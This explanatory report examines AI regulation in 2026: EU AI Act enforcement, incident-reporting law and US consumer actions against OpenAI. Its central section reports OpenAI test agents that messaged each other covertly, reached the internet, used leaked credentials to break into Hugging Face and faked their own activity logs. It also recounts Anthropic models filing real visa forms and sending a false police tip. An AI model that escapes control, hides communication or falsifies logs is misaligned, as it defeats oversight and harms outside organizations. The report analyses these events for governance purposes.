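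Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can weigh its test results, number of users and access to tools. Designation partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that a computing threshold misses small but dangerous models, although officials have to notice such a model first.

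Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must test the model by current standards, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use, and protect it against cyberattacks. They must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines by harms such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the Act itself requires companies to reduce risk, they cannot comply just by following a weak safety framework of their own, as they can under SB 53.

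### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in the detail, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that refuses has the same legal obligations as one that signs. A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard written at the Commission's request) replaces it. Under the provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that neither adheres to the Code nor meets such a standard must use some other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

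Signing the Code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirms that the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act. However, the Commission must take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine.

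Most of the relevant providers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no major Chinese developer appeared on the list.

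### From a question to a recall

The AI Office usually begins by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It did so during the year before it had any powers, and the Commission still calls the dialogues a first tool of choice. If a dialogue fails, the Commission can request the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance under Article 91. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the provider must answer.

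If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access evaluators can get. This can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it, up to the full access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators did. This is far more access than a Level 1 audit allows in the scheme that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

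The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert but has no veto. In Illinois, by contrast, the company chooses its own auditor.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern," so an office that lacks the staff to evaluate a model cannot use that power. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

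In urgent cases, the Commission can act sooner by issuing interim orders, including one that keeps a model off the market. Its implementing regulation allows this when the Commission initially finds that the provider has broken the law and that there is a risk of serious damage. A provider might challenge such an order in court by arguing that the Commission gave itself this power, because Articles 91 to 93 of the Act do not mention interim orders.

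Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's lawyers and outside experts can inspect the evidence. The Commission generally has five years from the violation to decide. Each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

### What the maximum fine can deter

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Take a hypothetical provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

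*0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million*.

Suppose this provider can save €20 million by skipping a required safety test, as in the earlier example. The expected fine exceeds the savings if the chance of paying the maximum is above about 3.3 percent. Under SB 53, the fine for a single violation would always be smaller than the savings.

The €15 million floor matters for providers with a turnover below €500 million. It is a heavy penalty for a small firm, but less than the €20 million in the example. Large providers can also have far more at stake than the cost of a test. If releasing a model before a rival were worth €1 billion, a company that cared only about money would accept a certain fine of €600 million. Being forced to withdraw the model would deter it better, because it would lose the gain. €600 million is also only the maximum, since the Commission must keep the fine proportionate to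 the gravity and duration of the violation.

The omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, than it has over the models inside them. When the same company makes both model and system, the AI Office can enter its business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million for the company in the example. The articles on models give it no power to inspect or to impose daily penalties. Officials may use information from an inspection for any purpose under the Act, so they could perhaps learn about a model by inspecting the chatbot built on it. But an American developer's most important records are probably in California, where EU officials cannot carry out inspections.

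### Who supervises whom

| Body | Whom or what it watches | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models; AI systems from the same company as the model; AI in very large online platforms | Request information, evaluate, demand changes, restrict or recall, fine |
| AI Board of member states | The AI Office's use of its powers | Advise before an evaluation; receive notice of measures |
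| Scientific panel | General-purpose models | Issue alerts; ask the Commission to request information |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems | Investigate and enforce; ask the AI Office to act |
| Bodies protecting fundamental rights | Compliance with EU law on rights, including non-discrimination | Obtain documents through the market surveillance authority |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems that EU institutions use | Supervise and enforce |
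| Court of Justice | The Commission, including the AI Office | Annul decisions; cancel, reduce or increase fines |

Power over general-purpose AI models is highly concentrated. Article 88, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the Commission exclusive authority over their providers. The AI Office is part of the Commission, and legally a reference to the office is a reference to the Commission. The same institution therefore proposed the Act, wrote the rules of procedure, runs the investigations and decides on the fines. This largely conflicts with Montesquieu's principle of separation of powers, although the European Parliament and the member states had to pass the Act, and a committee of member states approved the procedural rules.

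The Court of Justice provides a separate check on the Commission. It can review the Commission's decisions, and only it can give a binding interpretation of the Act. But it protects companies from too much enforcement better than it protects the public from too little, because a provider that is fined has a clear route to the court, while a citizen who thinks the Commission should have fined someone would find it much harder to bring a case.

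Several bodies can press the AI Office to act, but none can make it punish a provider. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The panel has 60 independent experts, and Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a simple majority of its members, so an alert needs 31 votes. The Commission may then use its powers but does not have to. A national authority has a little more leverage when it suspects a violation involving an AI system under the office's control, because the office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines to act. This duty makes the regulator the actor in Bovens's terms, meaning the party that must explain itself.

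Companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The office also has a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, a group broad enough to include the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. The other watchers depend heavily on what providers write about themselves, so these channels can supply the independent information that the redundancy model requires.

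Other rules make it harder for supervisors to share what they find. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under the omnibus, officials enforcing that law and officials enforcing the AI Act may use each other's information only if the company agrees. This protects companies from requests made under a pretext, but it also lets a company stop one team from using evidence that another team in the same institution already holds.

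The omnibus requires bodies that protect fundamental rights to request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, not directly from the company. If a country has not set up that authority, these bodies have nobody to ask, unless another law lets them approach the company themselves.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which resist giving up that authority.

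The exclusion covers some of the most dangerous government uses of AI, including mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which were the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. If a European defence ministry or intelligence service built a system solely for such purposes, none of the supervisors in the table could use the Act to inspect or stop it. National courts, parliaments and oversight committees might be able to inspect or stop it by other means, depending on the country.

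The word "exclusively" limits the gap. The Act still covers a system that police also use to investigate ordinary crime, and a general-purpose model on public sale, even if an army buys it. But it checks the developer more closely than the government that buys from it, because the AI Office could ask the model's provider how it tested the model but could not ask the army how it was using it.

### What the digital omnibus delayed

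The omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before a large part of the Act was due to apply. It left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule and postponed those for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and decisions on welfare benefits. The high-risk rules now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned.

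The legislators gave two reasons for the delay. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise those companies. Both are failures by the rule-makers, but the delay also harms the people the rules were meant to protect. For example, someone whom an algorithm wrongly flags for benefit fraud in early 2027 will not have the Act's high-risk safeguards.

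Some systems may be exempt for much longer. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The omnibus extends this exemption to further copies of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

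The legislators acted faster on sexual abuse. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company whose system is meant for other purposes still breaks the ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

### The first four months of enforcement

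The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who acts as a representative for providers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative, but the office wrote these requests as if providers already had their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. The office titled each request a "simple request." The omnibus lets a company decline to answer such a request about an AI system, but Article 91 makes no such exception for models.

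The public warnings became sharper in September, after news that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into outside systems. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

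In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three other organizations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that leading developers had received requests but did not name any. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

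This sequence supports backing friendly dialogue with formal powers, since dialogue alone did not get the office what it wanted. It also exposed a doubt about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions," but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, and neither company planned to attack anyone. However, Article 55 expressly requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Reading the Act to cover the incidents is more sensible, because a provider that may ignore the risks of testing cannot meet that requirement. The narrower reading still has support in the text, and only the Court of Justice can settle the matter. If the court adopted it, the AI Office could not monitor models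 before their release, when outsiders already know least about them.

### Too heavy or too thin

Companies have complained about the burden of the Act since before most of it applied. Meta said in 2025 that the Code of Practice created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the Act for two years, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules put European industry at a disadvantage. The legislators accepted part of this argument a year later, acknowledging in the omnibus that late standards and missing authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

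The complaint is convincing for high-risk systems. A small manufacturer cannot easily prove that its product meets a requirement when nobody has written the standard and its country has no office to ask. The complaint is weaker for frontier models, whose developers are few and rich and have mostly signed the Code. The computing threshold may become a problem in time. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations will cover smaller companies and less remarkable models, unless the Commission uses its power to change it.

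Critics on the other side think the AI Office is too small for its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus now says the office "shall be allocated adequate resources," but gives no figure and leaves the decision to the normal budget process. National authorities have a similar problem. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published the day after enforcement began, was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and fund them, a year after the deadline for naming them.

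The critics have the stronger case on frontier models. The AI Office's most valuable power is to examine a model with the same access as the company's own engineers, but it needs staff with comparable skills to use that power. It must recruit them on public salaries, in competition with the companies it supervises. Fines will not help pay for them, because penalties on AI systems go into the EU's general budget. The office can recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules on AI systems, but it must first have the staff to prove the violation.

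## The Hugging Face break-in and the duty to report incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, so the break-in was an accident rather than misuse. OpenAI told the public the day after it traced the attack to its own agents. California later concluded that SB 53 had not required the company to report it, which shows how much a reporting law depends on its definition of an incident.

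### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began in May, when agents in training started leaving one another messages in a shared internal system and then got online. One OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Their repairs happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.

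By July 8 the agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Many were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they began looking for the answers on other companies' systems. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. The agents entered the company's internal systems the next day and spread through them over the weekend. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

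Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained "limited private data." They had also entered a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and used four accounts on other services.

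A security alert at OpenAI on July 19 led to the discovery. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first public statement, on July 21. By late August, the company was calling it a "warning shot" that should never have happened.

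OpenAI took longer to disclose its own mistakes. Its technical report of August 26 showed that it had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The company also let METR and Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. The two research organizations agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. Their review covered a short period that began on June 26 according to Mission Local, or July 7 according to Fortune (2026), and ended on July 13, so it left out the sightings in May. OpenAI could set these terms because it had invited the reviewers and no authority had sent them.

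### Why California required no report

SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident." The law recognizes four kinds.

| Kind of incident | What the law covers | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised model weights | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage | No known harm on this scale |
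| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk; tests designed to elicit such deception do not count | Open to argument |

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold." He was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. Under the third, a developer that loses control of a model, even completely, has to report it only if someone is injured.

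The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests of deception does not obviously apply. OpenAI itself treated the break-in as evidence that agents could now take dangerous actions without human direction. The state could answer that agents stealing the answers to a test are a long way from killing 50 people. The wording supports reporting the break-in better than Snow's answer suggests, but it is vague enough that a company could decide in good faith not to report it.

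A report on the break-in alone would also have come too late to prevent it. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, so it would have had until August 4 to inform the state, two weeks after it told the public. If the law had covered the sightings in late May, a report would have been due by mid-June, nearly four weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Officials would have had time to ask why testing was continuing, although SB 53 gives them no power to stop it.

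### What Europe counts as a serious incident

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay." Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
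- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than SB 53, because a breach of rights can count even if nobody is injured. The break-in still fits the definition poorly. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so any disruption was reversible. If the agents had taken personal data, they might have caused a breach of EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Stealing test answers alone would not qualify, and it is unclear whether the cost of cleaning up after an attack counts as serious harm to property.

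Incidents involving RubyGems (a public repository of software packages) and an Australian health portal raise similar difficulties. Tampering with a repository can endanger every program that uses its packages, but the Act requires actual, irreversible disruption. Exposing medical records can greatly harm patients, but EU law on fundamental rights rarely protects the patients of an Australian service.

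The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, partly fills this gap. Under the code, signatories should submit an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack. But a signatory could argue that a voluntary code cannot add to the Act's definition.

There is also a dispute over whether the Act's exemption for research and testing covers the break-in. The exemption applies to work done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI says that an internal prototype it never meant to release carried out most of the attack, but that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already in use outside the company, repeated part of it and copied private test data to a public page. The exemption therefore fits the prototype much better than it fits Sol. Treating the two models differently would be hard in practice, because a company may need weeks to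 work out which model did what.

### Incidents at other companies

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' working systems. Google confirmed that its models had done the same during tests (*The Indian Express*, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts two stranger episodes that Anthropic described in October. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form but could not load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the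 police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months.

No AI law clearly required any of these disclosures. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the other companies' break-ins either. Hugging Face promised to contact affected customers "as required," which probably refers to ordinary data breach laws. Those laws apply more clearly to the victim of an attack than to the company whose model carried it out. Anthropic told the US government about the visa applications on its own initiative. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but Congress has not passed a law requiring this.

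Companies therefore disclosed a good deal without being forced to. They had reason to, since a victim may go public first and a company that hides an attack looks worse when the truth comes out. Those reasons are weaker when the victim does not know who attacked it. In May, agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident when Reuters linked the company to it in September. Voluntary reports cannot show how many such cases remain hidden.

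The Philadelphia case also shows that a duty to report incidents works only if developers have a duty to look for them. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report than one that monitors them well.

### How low to set the threshold

A reporting threshold set at deaths or huge losses is clear and spares officials excessive paperwork. The Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 on this ground, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." But severe accidents are rare, and a regulator that hears only about those learns very little before serious harm has occurred.

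A low threshold is also dangerous, because officials may receive more reports than they can study and miss important warnings. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten important warnings occur in a year. Under a broad law, officials receive 1,000 reports that include all ten warnings, but have time to study only 200. If they choose at random, they will find two of the ten on average. Under a narrow law, they receive 50 reports that include four of the warnings, and can read them all and find all four.

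If a short standard form helps officials sort the reports and pick out important ones three times as often as they would by chance, they find six of the ten under the broad law. A legislature that lowers the threshold should therefore pay for people to do this sorting. Singer and colleagues count it among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

A threshold can also be based on behavior instead of damage. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that takes this approach. According to Hoefer, it defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that fell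 short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agents' messages and internet access in May would almost certainly have met one of these definitions.

### Near misses in aviation

The aviation industry began collecting reports of near misses after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AI developers were in a similar position in 2026, when models from several of them broke out of tests within months of one another. The leading companies already had an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found its use in practice unclear.

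The United States responded to the crash by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, controllers and others report close calls in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines must report accidents to a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. The regulator gives up some chances to punish in exchange for information it would not otherwise get.

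*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on systems like this one to argue for combining mandatory and voluntary reporting of AI incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim) likewise counts events that could have caused harm as incidents.

Not every proposal would have covered the break-in. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts frontier AI in the same class as aviation and nuclear power, but its compulsory reporting begins only after a company has deployed a model, and the main model in the attack was never released.

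Aviation's system of protecting people who report incidents confidentially would be harder to set up in AI. Thousands of flights take off every day, so a report without names is hard to trace. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone could guess which one had lost control of several hundred agents. Pilots also file their own reports and are personally protected for doing so, whereas the AI laws require companies to report, and company lawyers will read each report first. Confidential reports from individual researchers would come closer to the aviation model.

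### Wiener's criticism and the case for the narrower law

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local. The text of the vetoed bill partly supports him. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own without a user's request, or when a developer's controls failed critically, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This applied even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased, so coverage was likely but not certain.

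Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that the older bill's compulsory audits and safety duties could have helped prevent such losses of control. OpenAI's account makes this plausible. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An auditor might have asked why the riskiest tests were not monitored, though the bill's annual audits might not have examined them before the attack.

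Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." Eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and called the risks hypothetical. One of them, Ro Khanna, still prefers federal regulation. Starting small was reasonable in 2024, because a legislature has reason to hesitate before imposing costs on an industry for harms that nobody has seen. But that argument depends on the law producing evidence for its own revision, and in this case the evidence came from the companies and the press rather than through SB 53.

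### Proposed repairs

In August, OpenAI also asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards," as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had previously opposed the law.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal for incident reporting on June 25, 2026, before the scandal but while OpenAI's agents were already exchanging messages. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about certain model capabilities or behavior, including evading human oversight, getting around safeguards and obtaining unauthorized access. The secretary would decide which models the law covers, and would have to inform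 congressional leaders within 48 hours of a report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

The bill exempts behavior that a test was designed to elicit, but only if the test alone produced it, the model is not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in production. An attack on an outside company would probably not meet those conditions. The near-miss clause applies when serious harm was likely and only luck, or someone outside the company, prevented it. If a developer's own safeguards stopped an attack at the last moment, the clause would not require a report, although other developers could learn a great deal from such a report.

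The maximum penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that filed a report 30 days late could be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company or to punish it for anything except breaking the reporting rules. Prosecutors could still act on facts they obtained independently, and agencies could use a report to prevent a risk to public safety.

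This protection addresses a real problem. As Hoefer observes, a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for. But the bill protects companies more than aviation rules protect pilots, because it covers serious accidents as well as near misses. A better law would protect prompt reports of near misses and allow reports of harm to be used in court.

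Two other House bills show how widely the proposals differ. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a voluntary program at NIST for collecting reports of AI flaws. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports, but only of events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu named the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger when they introduced the bill on July 23, yet the break-in began in a structured test. A likely explanation, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, is that the bill was drafted before either company had disclosed anything, since the draft is dated July 13.

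None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran's bill as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. A new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

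## State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission against OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers must obey the same general laws as other companies, so officials can act against them without waiting for a law about AI. By late October 2026, at least ten US states had sued OpenAI for deceiving or endangering consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. A year earlier, two state attorneys general had used charity law to make OpenAI change its restructuring plans.

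### Powers that need no AI law

Every US state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces a similar federal ban. Legislators deliberately wrote these laws broadly, defining violations by their effect on consumers, so the laws can cover products that nobody had imagined at the time, such as chatbots. They also give legal force to a company's promises, so if a developer advertises its product as safe, an attorney general can challenge that claim in court. A company could avoid such cases by promising less, but the ban on unfair practices would still apply.

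Officials can also demand evidence before they sue. A civil investigative demand is a subpoena that an agency can issue without a judge's approval. It can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Such a demand can obtain emails that employees didn't expect officials to read, unlike the summaries that companies write for the state under California's SB 53.

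Charity law gives state attorneys general a third power, which is to oversee the directors of charities, because charities have no shareholders to do so. This matters for OpenAI because it began as a nonprofit. Anthropic, Google and Meta did not, and attorneys general have no comparable power over them.

### The review of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later built a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and in 2024 it planned to end that control. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).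 She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI changed its plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and the nonprofit kept control of it. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object, on these main conditions:

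- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its information.

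The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the state a continuing role. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, a weakening of its own power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days do not begin if the notice omits material facts. OpenAI pays for any experts the state hires to review such a change. Its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

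These terms give the attorney general a good deal of information about OpenAI but less power to compel it to act. He receives notice of changes, but he would have to go to court to stop one he disliked. The agreement sets no penalties. OpenAI may reduce the safety committee's authority as long as it tells him first, and its promise to keep reducing risks to teenagers contains no standard that a judge could apply. His consent depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, so he could reopen the matter if a material statement proved false. By then, however, it would be very hard to undo the restructuring of a company that Florida's lawyers say is worth more than $850 billion.

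Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the restructuring, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in an article by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The conditions partly support his view, since they require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board and allowed a year to arrange this. The rest can serve on both boards, an overlap similar to the one Montesquieu criticized among Venetian nobles.

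The attorneys general still achieved something substantial, since the nonprofit would have lost control altogether under the original plan. But legal authority does not guarantee close supervision. The safety committee has the authority to review both how OpenAI develops models and how it releases them, but this did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in nine months later.

### Florida's suit

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had been investigating the company over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. He widened the inquiry after learning that the accused killer in another case had also used ChatGPT. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged a crime.

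On June 1, 2026, Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that they marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage self-harm, help people plan violence and collect children's data without parental consent. Its ten counts include negligence and fraud. The table shows the claims that best illustrate how general law applies to a chatbot.

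| Claim | What Florida must show | Florida's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to that person's detriment | OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and overstated its safety testing |
| Unfair practice | Substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | OpenAI released a risky product without adequate tests or age checks |
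| Unconscionable practice | No meaningful choice for the consumer, and terms that unreasonably favor the company | Users, including children, must take OpenAI's terms or leave them |
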